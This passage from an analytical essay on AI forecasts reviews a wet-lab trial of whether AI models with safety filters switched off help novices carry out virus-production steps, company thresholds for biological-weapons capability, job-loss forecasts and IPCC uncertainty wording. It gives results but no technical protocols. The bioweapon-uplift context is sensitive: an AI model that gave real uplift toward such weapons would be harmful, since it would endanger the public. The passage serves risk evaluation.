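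Earlier studies of hands-on laboratory work were rare, and most were very short or had ten participants or fewer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger study, which Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had very little laboratory experience. They worked without guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that together resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. For safety, the study used a virus that can't replicate on its own.

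Participants were randomly assigned to two groups. The 76 people in the first group could use the internet, but with AI tools blocked. The 77 in the second could use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

| Task | Succeeded with AI and internet | Succeeded with internet only |
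|---|---|---|
| Pipetting accurately (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extra) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Before the trial began, the researchers chose completion of all three core tasks as their main measure. Only four people with AI and five without completed them all, a ratio of 0.79 with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with AI cutting novices' success by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. Two more successes in the AI group would have raised the ratio to about 1.2.

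Despite its 153 participants, the trial had the same weakness as the small invented one. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the tasks proved much harder. At the rates they saw, a real doubling of the odds of success would have produced a statistically significant result only about 36% of the time.

Hong and colleagues then combined all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned in advance. The model estimated a 1.42-fold uplift for a typical task of this kind, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people reached the step with AI than without it. The clearest benefit was in growing cells, where 80% of people who attended at least 35 sessions succeeded with AI and 63% without, a significant difference. People can quote the completion rates to argue that AI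 doesn't help novices or the 1.4-fold increase to argue that it does, since the paper's abstract reports both.

Part of the gap between test scores and laboratory results came from how people used the models. Two fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image, though judging the health of cells partly depends on seeing them. The models often gave wrong answers about which materials to use for assembling DNA, and a novice would struggle to notice these errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Between weeks two and eight, people with AI became less confident that it was helping them, while people without it became more confident that it would have helped.

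The result also surprised forecasters. Specialists and superforecasters had expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to finish the core tasks, a 2.25-fold uplift. Forecasters have mostly underestimated how fast AI's test scores would rise, but here they overestimated how much AI would help people with difficult hands-on tasks.

### Two reports in the same month

The International AI Safety Report came out in February 2026, just before this result. In its section on biological risks, Bengio and colleagues wrote that in a "recently published real-world uplift study" AI systems had provided "substantial assistance" on proxy tasks for acquiring biological weapons. The study was the Claude Opus 4 planning trial. Its participants wrote plans, but a reader could easily take "real-world" to mean that they worked in a laboratory. The section also gives neither the size of the effect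 nor the number of participants.

The same passage mentions another trial, jointly funded by the Frontier Model Forum, whose results were not yet out. This was Active Site's trial. The Forum had announced a large laboratory study of novices with the same design and the same co-funder, the nonprofit Sentinel Bio, and Hong and colleagues name both organizations as funders. Their paper, dated 18 February, cites the safety report and appeared less than three weeks after it.

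The participants had finished their work on 22 August 2025, well before the safety report's evidence cut-off. The funders had agreed that an independent board of biosafety and national security experts would review the results before release, which may explain some of the delay. Because publishing results in this field can be dangerous, an assessment may often have to come out while the most relevant result is complete but unreleased.

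A critic could set "substantial assistance" beside "no significant difference" and accuse the safety report of exaggerating. The two results are compatible, because AI can improve a written plan without making its author any better at growing cells. The safety report was also fairly careful. It called the evidence of real-world uplift mixed, reported the earlier null results, and said larger studies were needed. Its weak point was the phrase "real-world uplift study", which claimed more than a planning trial could support.

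Commentators also simplified the new result. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, with a title beginning *LLMs Didn't Help Novices Build Viruses*, gives the completion rates correctly and explains that the difference was not significant, but the title presents the lack of a significant effect as a lack of any help. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, gives a better account by discussing the laboratory trial together with Zhang and colleagues' computer-based one, and calls the combined picture "nuanced and useful".

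Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters' estimates of biological risk also moved into a notably narrower range after they saw the trial's results and each other's answers. It's unclear how much of this convergence came from the trial itself. The forecasters also estimated that if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift among novices, a human-caused outbreak would be only twice as likely.

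### What a null result leaves open

The laboratory trial is decent evidence against a very large effect from the models of mid-2025. It gave novices an equipped laboratory, the right materials somewhere on the shelves, and models that didn't refuse, all of which a real attacker would have to arrange.

The result is much weaker evidence about late 2026. The AI group started with models such as o3 and Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came out before the eight-week trial ended. By November 2026 Anthropic alone had released several more generations of models. People have also had more practice with AI, and agents can now operate specialised biology software for them. Hong and colleagues warned that their results may not be a suitable estimate of "worst-case frontier risk". Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the trial with 2026 models.

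Novices may also be the wrong people to test. Someone with several years of laboratory experience can ask better questions and recognise a bad answer, and Bengio and colleagues say it is unsettled whether AI mainly helps such people or beginners. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development" (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*). This suggests that a trial of undergraduates, whatever its result, leaves out some of the people governments should worry about, though it doesn't show that the models gave the scientists much help.

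### "Could not rule out"

While this evidence was coming in, several AI companies added safeguards to the models they released in 2025 because, as Bengio and colleagues summarise it, testing "could not rule out" that the models might meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) used this reasoning for Claude Opus 4. OpenAI called its safeguards for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 a "precautionary approach" in the absence of "definitive evidence".

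"We could not rule out dangerous uplift" describes the state of the company's evidence. Suppose a model is dangerous if it at least doubles novices' success. The phrase then means that the company's results are compatible with a ratio of 2 or more, not that the ratio is that high or even that it probably is. The laboratory trial's main result had an interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so it could rule out neither a doubling nor a halving.

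This makes the statement very hard to refute. A later trial that found no uplift would not contradict it, because the company described only what it knew at the time. To prove it wrong, a critic would have to show that the company already had evidence that ruled out the danger. Weak testing also makes the statement easier to defend, since a company that had run no trials could truthfully say the same thing.

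If a mistake could kill a great many people and a filter would burden users relatively little, "could not rule out" is a good enough reason for a company to add safeguards without waiting for proof. But safeguards can burden users considerably. Anthropic explains in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that it launched Claude Fable 5, its most capable general-access model of June 2026, with almost all biology queries blocked, including ordinary questions from biologists. How long such a restriction should last depends on the likelihood of the danger, which "could not rule out" leaves unstated.

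The formula causes more trouble inside an assessment. The safety report lists the companies' decisions among its key developments, as a sign that advances in AI have heightened concern about biological weapons. A hurried reader may conclude that tests showed the models to be dangerous. The summary also merges different cases. Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think triggered the company's "early warning" alert, which means that a model may be approaching a dangerous level, whereas OpenAI decided to treat its models as having reached one.

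Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews AI companies' safety documents, also objects to the whole process in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), saying that companies gather a lot of data and then decide largely on "vibes". An official who reads that a company couldn't rule something out doesn't learn how likely it is or what evidence would have changed the company's mind.

Anthropic has partly moved away from the formula. *Section 2*, a summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, notes that the policy the company adopted in February 2026 puts less emphasis on ruling capabilities in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk. The policy still includes thresholds.

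### Anthropic's two thresholds in 2026

Anthropic now has one threshold for known chemical and biological weapons and a higher one for new ones, both defined in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. A model reaches the lower threshold, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use a knownweapon capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it can stand in for the scarce experts whom even a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon.

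Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, counts as having reached the lower threshold but not the higher. In the model's *System Card* (2026), Anthropic says it treats the model "as having CB-1 capabilities". The word "treats" reflects some of the company's earlier caution. In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic says it is difficult to be fully confident whether a model passes CB-1, and that it has "conservatively treated" earlier models as if they did. An assessment that wrote "Claude Opus 5.5 can help novices make biological weapons" would present a safety decision as a finding.

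The judgment about the higher threshold has been less steady. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June, it placed the model below CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The contents page of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows that the company changed the definition of the threshold in August, so "below CB-2" didn't refer to exactly the same standard in November as it did in June.

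These judgments rest partly on experts' opinions, which vary. The card describes three chemistry experts' ratings of Mythos 5.1. Two rated its help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, and the third gave it 0 on a scale from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning that the model saved an expert meaningful time. In a separate exercise on protecting crops, teams of biologists worked with AI specialists for 16 hours. The graders couldn't reliably tell the plant disease specialists' plans from those of general microbiologists, which suggests that AI had made up for much of the missing expertise. But every team had the model, so there was no comparison group and the exercise could not measure uplift.

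MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside critique of the Mythos 5.1 decision, objects to relying on labour-intensive tests and calls for new tests and independent assessment. It also points out that the newest automated test for CB-2 dated from May 2026, several months and more than one model earlier.

Claude Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. Anthropic again judged the model below CB-2.

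Mowshowitz quotes the results behind that judgment. Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. In two planning exercises, 27 of 32 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. But people's impressions of AI's usefulness are weak evidence, as the laboratory trial showed when its two groups moved in opposite directions. No plan so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overestimates how new its ideas are.

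Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 probably falls short of the threshold but asks "what kind of higher number would have triggered" it. Each model does somewhat better than the last, and each time the company decides the improvement isn't enough. Mowshowitz expects that somebody will eventually find a way around the models' remaining weaknesses, and doubts that this testing will detect the change in advance.

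## Forecasts of job losses from AI

Job losses are harder to forecast than what AI can do, because employers, customers and workers all affect the outcome. By late 2026 AI had reached several test scores years earlier than most experts expected. But US unemployment, which the head of Anthropic had warned could reach 10 to 20%, was 4.0% in November, down from 4.5% a year before.

### From tasks to jobs

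A forecast of job losses from AI can be wrong even if it correctly predicts what AI will be able to do. A new ability reduces employment only if employers adopt it and then decide to employ fewer people rather than produce more with the same staff. The people they let go or never hire must also fail to find other work, including work that AI creates.

In a hypothetical occupation of 100,000 people, AI can do 40% of the work. If firms employing half of these workers adopt it fully, the occupation can produce the same output with 20,000 fewer people. But if lower prices raise sales by 10%, it needs 88,000 people, and if sales rise by 25%, it needs all 100,000 again. If firms employing only a tenth of the workers adopt AI fully, 4,000 jobs are lost even if sales don't rise. Forecasters who all know the correct figure of 40% could therefore predict anything from no job losses to 20,000.

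None of these steps is easy to measure. Bengio and colleagues report that the share of American workers using general-purpose AI rose from 30% in December 2024 to 46% by the middle of 2025. The sector figures they cite range from 18% in information businesses to 1.4% in construction and agriculture, which are too low to be measures of the same thing. In most experiments in real workplaces, AI raised productivity on particular tasks by 15 to 30%, but a firm can use that gain to expand or to cut jobs.

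The effect also depends on which part of a job AI takes over. If it does the expert part, more people can do the job, so employment can grow while pay falls. If it does the easy part, the job requires more skill, so pay rises and employment falls. A forecaster who knows only that AI can do half of an occupation's tasks can't tell which outcome to expect.

### How exposure gets read as loss

Exposure is the degree to which AI could perform or assist with the tasks of a job. It doesn't predict job losses, though many people read it as if it did.

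The best-known example is the claim in Frey and Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013) that 47% of American jobs are at risk. They took 70 occupations whose prospects they felt sure about and labelled each one as automatable or not. The question they used, quoted in Business Insider's *Here's The Percentage Odds That Your Job Gets Replaced By A Robot*, was whether state-of-the-art equipment could perform the job's tasks, given enough data. An algorithm then learned how the labels related to nine features of each occupation, such as originality, persuasion and finger dexterity, and estimated the probability that each of the 702 occupations in their data was automatable.

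Frey and Osborne called a probability above 0.7 "high risk", and occupations above that threshold employed 47% of American workers in 2010. Another 19% worked in occupations between 0.3 and 0.7, so a threshold of 0.3 would have raised the headline figure to 66%. When the researchers trained the algorithm on half of their labels, it predicted the other half well, scoring almost 0.9 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This shows that their judgments were consistent with one another, but the test couldn't show whether they were right about the future.

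Frey and Osborne wrote that these occupations were potentially automatable "over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". They said they were not forecasting how the mix of occupations would change, and they left out any new jobs. Business Insider quoted the sentence about a decade or two, but its headline was about the odds that a robot would replace the reader. It also mistook the 47% for a share of the 702 occupations instead of a share of workers.

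The paper is partly responsible for this reading. Elsewhere in it, Frey and Osborne suggest treating the probabilities as a rough timeline, and write that computers are likely to replace most transport workers and most office support staff. Those passages amount to a forecast, and its first decade ended in 2023.

Other researchers got much lower figures. *Automation and the future of work*, a follow-up by the same two authors that the Institute for the Future of Work also published, mentions estimates of 9% from the University of Mannheim and 14% from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. A fivefold difference between answers to similar questions probably reflects the researchers' methods more than anything they observed about the jobs.

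Exposure estimates also go out of date as the technology changes. Frey and Osborne found that low-paid jobs were the most susceptible to automation, and that science, engineering, arts and media jobs were among the least. They gave mathematicians as an example of workers protected by the creativity of their work. Language models have since become good at writing, translation, programming and mathematics, and demand for freelance writing and translation fell sharply after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022.

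The International AI Safety Report uses a newer figure. In the summary of its section on jobs, Bengio and colleagues write that around 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 40% in emerging ones "are exposed" to general-purpose AI. In the main text, they attribute these numbers to a single study and call the jobs "highly exposed", a stronger claim. They also explain that exposure includes jobs in which AI would complement the worker. Some of the 60% may therefore be jobs in which AI makes workers more productive and better paid, and the figure doesn't specify when jobs will be affected or whether workers will benefit.

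The International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, reported in 2025 that one in four workers worldwide was in an occupation with some exposure to generative AI. It thought most of those jobs were more likely to change than disappear, according to Greathouse (2026), in *AI is breaking the career ladder. We need a career lattice*. An official who read "60%" in one report and "one in four" in another could easily conclude that experts disagree about how many jobs will go, but neither number is an estimate of job losses.

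### 85 million jobs by 2025

In October 2020, the World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs* estimated that by 2025 a shift in the division of labour between people and machines might displace 85 million jobs, while 97 million new roles might emerge, across 15 industries and 26 economies.

The Forum based its numbers on a survey of large companies that received 291 usable responses, about half of them from human resources departments. On average, the companies expected "increasingly redundant" roles to shrink from 15.4% of their workforce to 9% by 2025, and emerging professions to grow from 7.8% to 13.5%. The Forum then scaled up these expected changes.

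The companies surveyed had 7.7 million employees between them, so a fall of 6.4 percentage points is about half a million jobs. The published figure was scaled up to about 170 times that. The survey left out firms with fewer than 100 employees and the informal sector, and the Forum advised caution about treating the results as representative of an entire industry or country.

The two totals are also hard to reconcile with the survey. The companies expected redundant roles to lose a larger share of the workforce (6.4 points) than emerging ones would gain (5.7 points), yet the Forum's totals of 85 million jobs displaced and 97 million created amount to a net gain of 12 million. To match those percentages, the workforce would have to be 1.3 billion people for the first total and 1.7 billion for the second. Different weights for countries and industries might explain the gap, but the chapter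 that presents the totals includes no explanation.

Probably no one could have checked either total in 2025, because labour statistics record how many people work in an occupation but seldom why the number changed, and the forecast was about one cause. The categories also overlap, with business services managers and machinery repairers appearing in both the Forum's list of the 20 roles with the fastest-growing demand and its list of the 20 with falling demand, presumably because employers' expectations differed. The Forum could have asked the same companies in 2025 whether redundant roles had fallen to 9% of their staff, which would at least have tested the survey.

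Two years earlier the Forum had forecast 75 million jobs lost and 133 million created, according to the NZ Herald, so the expected net gain fell from 58 million to 12 million from one edition to the next. The newspaper also reported that the new division of labour "will upend and eliminate" some 85 million jobs, where the Forum had written that it "may" displace them. Many readers will have seen the 85 million figure without the "may" or the forecast of 97 million new jobs.

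### Half of all entry-level office jobs

The most widely quoted forecast of job losses comes from Dario Amodei. On 28 May 2025, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported an interview in which he said AI "could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs" and that unemployment could rise to between 10 and 20% within one to five years. Two months earlier, he had predicted that AI would soon write nearly all code.

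Axios was paraphrasing Amodei there, not quoting him directly. It is unclear whether "one to five years" applies to the entry-level jobs as well as to unemployment. The closest direct quotation describes a world in which cancer is cured, the economy grows by 10% a year and "20% of people don't have jobs", which Axios presents as "one very possible scenario". The interview therefore contains something like a forecast and something like a scenario, with no probability for either.

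Counting from publication, the forecast period runs from 28 May 2026 to 28 May 2030, so it has begun, but the forecast hasn't failed. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) puts the American labour force at 170.5 million in November, of whom 6.9 million were unemployed. At 10% unemployment, 17.1 million people would be out of work, 10.2 million more than in November. At 20%, 34.1 million would be, an increase of 27.2 million. To reach even 10% by May 2030, the number of unemployed people would have to rise by about 240,000 a month on average. Over the past year it has fallen by about 76,000 a month.

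In July 2026 Peter McCrory, head of economics at Amodei's company, Anthropic, argued that AI had caused no material rise in American unemployment. Fortune (2026) described this as in sharp tension with Amodei's warnings, which he had repeated in an essay that January. But both could be right, because McCrory was describing events so far and Amodei was predicting future job losses.

In September, Anthropic described how the American job market might change under three levels of disruption from AI. The National covered these scenarios in *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026), under a headline that gave a single outcome within four years. A company that publishes three scenarios can expect the press to quote one of them as its forecast.

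Amodei also meant the warning to change what happens. He told Axios that workers would be a little better off if he managed to warn people, and he proposed a tax on the use of AI models. If governments respond and unemployment stays low, critics will count the forecast as a failure even though it may have helped prevent job losses.

### What employment studies have found

Bengio and colleagues cite national studies from Denmark and the United States that have so far found no link between overall employment and how exposed an occupation was to AI or how far its workers had adopted it.

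Apollo Global Management, an investment firm, reached a similar result using a different method. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026) used records of how people use Anthropic's Claude to sort 321 occupations into heavy and light users of AI. They then compared how employment and pay changed in the two groups between 2015 and 2025 (a difference-in-differences analysis). They detected no effect on employment, but after 2023, real wage growth was 6.7% lower in the occupations that used AI heavily. They conclude that firms are taking AI's gains through lower pay rather than fewer staff.

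If they are right, a forecast of job losses can be wrong because AI harmed workers in a different way. But the wage result needs some caution. The effect was largest among service workers, at 24.3%, and absent among top earners, which is odd for a technology used mostly in well-paid office jobs. The method controls for constant differences between occupations and for shocks that hit all occupations equally, but not for a shock that hit low-paid work in particular, and the pandemic may well have been one.

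The evidence of lost jobs mainly concerns young workers. Several studies, including some based on payroll records, found that since late 2022 employment had fallen among early-career Americans in the occupations most exposed to AI, while it held steady or grew among older workers in the same occupations. The 15% decline that the UN panel cites for workers aged 22 to 25 is relative to some other group. If employment in the comparison group grew by 10%, a relative decline of 15% would be an actual fall of 6.5%. Another study found that firms in Britain with high exposure to AI had slowed their hiring, particularly for junior positions.

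These results are compatible with the finding of no overall effect. If the affected young workers held 2% of all jobs, losing 15% of those jobs would reduce total employment by 0.3%, which a national study could easily miss.

Comparing young and older workers in the same occupation is a good design, because anything that hurt the whole occupation should have affected both. But a hiring freeze, whatever the reason for it, mostly hurts people about to start their careers. Higher interest rates, or the end of the hiring boom that followed the pandemic, could therefore produce the same gap between age groups. The timing also fits poorly with AI as the cause, because the decline began around the release of ChatGPT, when AI was far weaker than it is now and few firms had reorganised their work around it.

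Most of these studies also measure exposure to AI rather than use of it, because data on which occupations have adopted AI is scarce. The British result is useful here because it follows individual firms, but a firm with high exposure may have made little use of AI.

### 1.5 million missing jobs

In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a new nonprofit that helps workers adapt to AI, published the largest estimate of the losses so far. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than the 33.4 million it would have if growth had followed its path from 2005 to 2019. The researchers say the gap comes from reduced hiring rather than layoffs.

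The size of the shortfall depends on what one assumes would have happened otherwise. The same researchers found that white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, less than half the shortfall. In February, the institute's chief economist, Gad Levanon, discussed a similar group of industries. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) reports that their employment had fallen 1.9% since a peak in November 2022, after growing by an average of 569,000 jobs a year from 2010 to 2019. These industries have about a fifth of American jobs, so 1.9% is roughly 600,000. If the earlier growth had continued for three more years, they would have added 1.7 million jobs instead.

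| Compared with | White-collar jobs missing |
|---|---|
| The number in April 2023 | 0.7 million |
| The path of 2005–2019, continued to 2026 | 1.5 million |
| The peak of November 2022, plus growth at the 2010–2019 rate | about 2.3 million (early 2026) |

The industries behind the last row may not match the others exactly, but most of the difference comes from the choice of baseline. The 2010s were a long recovery from a recession, so growth in those years was faster than growth over a period that includes the recession. Starting at the November 2022 peak also treats the pandemic hiring boom as normal.

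None of these figures shows that AI is the cause. The researchers caution that higher interest rates and the reversal of pandemic hiring may have contributed. Yet the subtitle of their report, as given on the Burning Glass Institute's website, begins "How AI is narrowing the first rung of office careers", without that caution.

The best evidence that AI has played a part is a comparison between industries. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job advertisements in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8% below its 2021–2026 average, while in the wider economy it was almost exactly at its average. Interest rates could explain this difference only if they affected AI-using industries more than others. That is possible, since those industries probably include technology companies that hired heavily during the pandemic.

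RAISE US was founded to deal with job losses from AI, so it also has a reason to look for them, although that doesn't make the number wrong. Boak (2026), in *AI is plowing through the workplace*, lists Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and the OpenAI Foundation among the organisation's partners, and it is starting with more than $500 million to spend on retraining and similar schemes.

Even if AI had caused the whole shortfall of 1.5 million, and every missing worker were added to the unemployed, the American unemployment rate would be about 4.9%, far below Amodei's forecast.

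### Who decides whether a forecast came true

The government's monthly unemployment rate is an imperfect test of Amodei's forecast because it leaves out anyone who has stopped looking for work. In the year to November 2026, the labour force shrank by about a million people and the number in work fell by 123,000. The unemployment rate fell by half a point over that year, but it would have risen slightly, to 4.6%, if everyone in that million had stayed in the labour force and been unemployed.

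The same monthly release includes a separate survey of employers, in which the number of jobs grew by about 800,000 over roughly the same period. A critic and a defender of the forecast can therefore cite the same government document and disagree about whether employment rose or fell. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, writes that unemployment fell for what economists call the wrong reason, but also quotes an economist who called the same figures "awesomely strong".

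The other part of the forecast, about entry-level white-collar jobs, is even harder to check. Amodei didn't define these jobs, and the monthly release doesn't count them separately. The nearest figure in it is the unemployment rate of graduates aged 25 and over, which fell from 2.9% to 2.4% in a year, but most people in their first office job are younger than 25. A defender of the forecast could instead cite employment at financial companies, which has fallen by 129,000 since May 2025, the month of the interview.

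The unemployment rate alone doesn't show whether AI caused a change in employment. If an ordinary recession pushed unemployment to 10% in 2028, Amodei would probably get credit for the forecast even though his reasoning was wrong. If AI eliminated five million office jobs while care homes and building sites hired five million people, unemployment might not change at all. His forecast would then be wrong about unemployment, despite being right about AI's effect on office work.

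A forecast of job losses is harder to judge if it doesn't state a baseline, because people can choose one afterwards. "Half of all entry-level jobs" could mean half of the jobs that existed in May 2025, or half of those that would have existed in 2030 without AI. Nobody can observe the second number, so the forecast's defenders and critics can each estimate it in their own favour.

### An assessment with no number for losses

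The International AI Safety Report avoided these arguments by giving no figure for job losses. Bengio and colleagues write that economists disagree about how large the effects will be. Some expect modest effects and little change in total employment. Others argue that if AI outperforms people at nearly all tasks, wages and employment will fall a great deal. The report attributes much of the disagreement to different assumptions about whether AI will eventually do nearly everything more cheaply than people, and whether new kinds of work will appear.

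This has held up well. Low unemployment in November 2026 doesn't contradict it, and 10% unemployment in 2029 wouldn't either. It is also a fair account of the research, since the studies it cites reach different conclusions and there is no reliable way to estimate job losses from exposure. If the report had printed Amodei's range, critics could already be comparing it with the 4.0% figure.

A labour ministry has to decide how much money to set aside for unemployment benefits and how many retraining places to fund. "Economists disagree" is compatible with either a 1% or a 30% chance of ten million more unemployed people, and those chances call for very different budgets. The report doesn't give the number of economists who hold each view, the probability any of them gives the severe outcome, or the size of the modest effects.

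Other organisations have given a range. In *Workforce in motion*, a report by the consultancy McKinsey, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 11 million Americans in declining occupations may need to move to new jobs, with a range of 6 to 16 million depending on how fast employers adopt automation and how that affects demand for labour. They also think the economy could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces. These numbers may be wrong, and critics will be able to say so, but a ministry can plan retraining for 6 million people and work out what to do if the figure is 16 million.

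The safety report also didn't connect its jobs section to its own evidence on capabilities. According to the jobs section, disruption to work would probably speed up if AI agents became able to reliably manage longer and more complex tasks within a few years. The capabilities chapter had projected that, on current trends, AI would complete software tasks lasting several days by 2030. An official who read only the jobs section wouldn't have learned that the report projected this condition would be met, at least for software, if current trends continued.

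Instead of forecasting job losses, Bengio and colleagues suggest that governments monitor adoption, employment, wages and the skills employers ask for. Monitoring is sensible but slow. Employment among exposed young workers began to fall in late 2022, and the report lists the studies that detected the decline among research published since January 2025. A ministry that waited for those studies would have learned of the decline more than two years after it started, and still would not have known whether AI caused it.

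## How to word a claim about the future

The IPCC's claim about the Himalayan glaciers was quite well worded by the standards of most predictions about AI. It gave an event, a year, a likelihood and a condition, but it didn't define when a glacier counts as having disappeared, and no research supported it. Good wording can't make up for a lack of research, but the wording of a sound claim determines whether officials can use it and whether anyone can later tell if it was right.

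A complete claim about the future has seven parts, and many of the claims that have caused trouble lacked at least one.

| Part | What it tells the reader | A claim that lacked it |
|---|---|---|
| Event | What will happen, and to whom | Amodei's 90% of code, which didn't say whose code |
| Test | Which measurement will settle it, and who makes it | The safety report's "long or complex tasks" |
| Date or range | When it will happen | The UN panel's "long term" |
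| Probability | How likely it is | Unemployment of 10 to 20% |
| Conditions | What the authors assume | African harvests down by half, a figure for dry years only |
| Source | What the claim rests on | The glacier date |
| Grounds for revision | What evidence would change the authors' minds | "Could not rule out" dangerous help with biological weapons |

### High confidence on little evidence

By 2007, the IPCC already had rules for stating uncertainty. "High confidence" meant about an 8 in 10 chance of being correct, and "very high confidence" meant at least 9 in 10. After the glacier error, the United Nations and the IPCC asked the InterAcademy Council, an association of national science academies, to review how the IPCC worked. *Climate change assessments* (2010), the council's report, concluded that IPCC authors had often misapplied the rules in the impacts volume.

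Some statements, including the claim about African harvests, carried high confidence although little evidence supported them. Another put the cost of adapting low-lying coasts to rising seas at 5 to 10% of GDP or more, based on a few unpublished studies.

Other statements were too vague to refute. The IPCC had high confidence that health risks from heatwaves would increase in Central and Eastern Europe, but didn't say when or under what conditions. It had very high confidence that "some future impacts" of climate change would harm nearly all European regions. One bad effect in each region, at any time, would make that true. The InterAcademy Council also noted that the words "up to" arguably made the harvest claim certain to be true, since a fall of 5% satisfies "up to 50%".

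Vague wording and high confidence tend to go together, because authors can honestly be more confident when they claim less. Anyone could be very confident that AI will affect the job market by 2030, but might give only a 20% chance to a specific fall in employment in a particular group of occupations. The council therefore recommended that authors give probabilities only for well-defined outcomes and only when they have enough evidence, and that they explain how they arrived at them.

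### The IPCC's two scales

The IPCC revised its rules in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010), which set out one scale for likelihood and another for confidence.

Likelihood is the probability of a defined outcome, and each term on the scale stands for a range of percentages. US intelligence analysts use a similar scale, set out in the 2015 version of their analytic standards (Intelligence Community Directive 203), but the same words stand for different percentages.

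| IPCC term | IPCC range | Nearest US intelligence term | US intelligence range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Almost certain | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | Likely | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
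| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |

An intelligence analyst would call a 60% chance "likely", while an IPCC author would call it "about as likely as not". The IPCC's ranges also overlap, so an author can truthfully describe a 95% chance as either "likely" or "very likely". The intelligence ranges meet only at their edges, so analysts have less room to choose a weaker word.

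Confidence is a judgment of how well founded a finding is. Authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. They then combine the two ratings into one of five confidence levels, from very low to very high. Authors and readers have not been supposed to convert these levels into probabilities since 2010.

The InterAcademy Council doubted that anyone needed both a probability scale and a confidence scale. One could have very high confidence that a throw of two sixes is extremely unlikely, but the Council suggested simply saying that two sixes are extremely unlikely. James Painter, who has studied how journalists report climate risks, disagrees. In Future Earth's *Medium confusion*, he says probabilities are easier to grasp than confidence levels "but you do need both". The statistician David Spiegelhalter also sympathises with the IPCC's approach.

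The second scale, confidence, matters more for AI than for dice. Suppose two groups of experts each give a 20% chance that a capability will arrive by 2029, but one group has a long record of similar cases and the other is guessing. An official who must act today should treat the two estimates alike, but one who can wait a year should expect new evidence to change the guess much more. The US directive keeps likelihood and confidence separate by barring analysts from stating both in the same sentence. Analysts are also asked, where appropriate, to name the developments that would change their judgment.

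Some of the guidance note's other advice would help people who write AI assessments. Groups of experts tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it, so Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest that members write down their own estimates before discussing them. They also warn against staying too close to the figure in the previous edition, and against writing "about as likely as not" to mean "we don't know". They prefer numbers to words when a writer knows enough to give a probability range.

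### Words beside numbers

In experiments by David Budescu and colleagues (2009), cited by the InterAcademy Council, people interpreted terms such as "very likely" very differently, even with the IPCC's scale in front of them. Their interpretations were closer to the intended meaning when the sentence itself gave both the term and its numerical range. With words alone, according to the council, people may underestimate high probabilities and overestimate low ones.

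A sentence that makes a claim about the future needs to give the probability as a number, even if a table at the front of the assessment defines words like "unlikely". The number should probably come before the word, because forecasters who wrote "unlikely" with "20%" in brackets lost nearly as much credibility when the event happened as those who wrote only "unlikely". The word can also be left out, since "a 10 to 20% chance" is clear without it.

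### What climate models got right

Many forecasts depend on something the forecaster can't predict. Climate scientists calculate how much the planet will warm for a given change in greenhouse gases, but emissions depend on economies and governments. The scientists' projections are therefore conditional, and they can be compared with actual warming either as published or after correcting for actual emissions.

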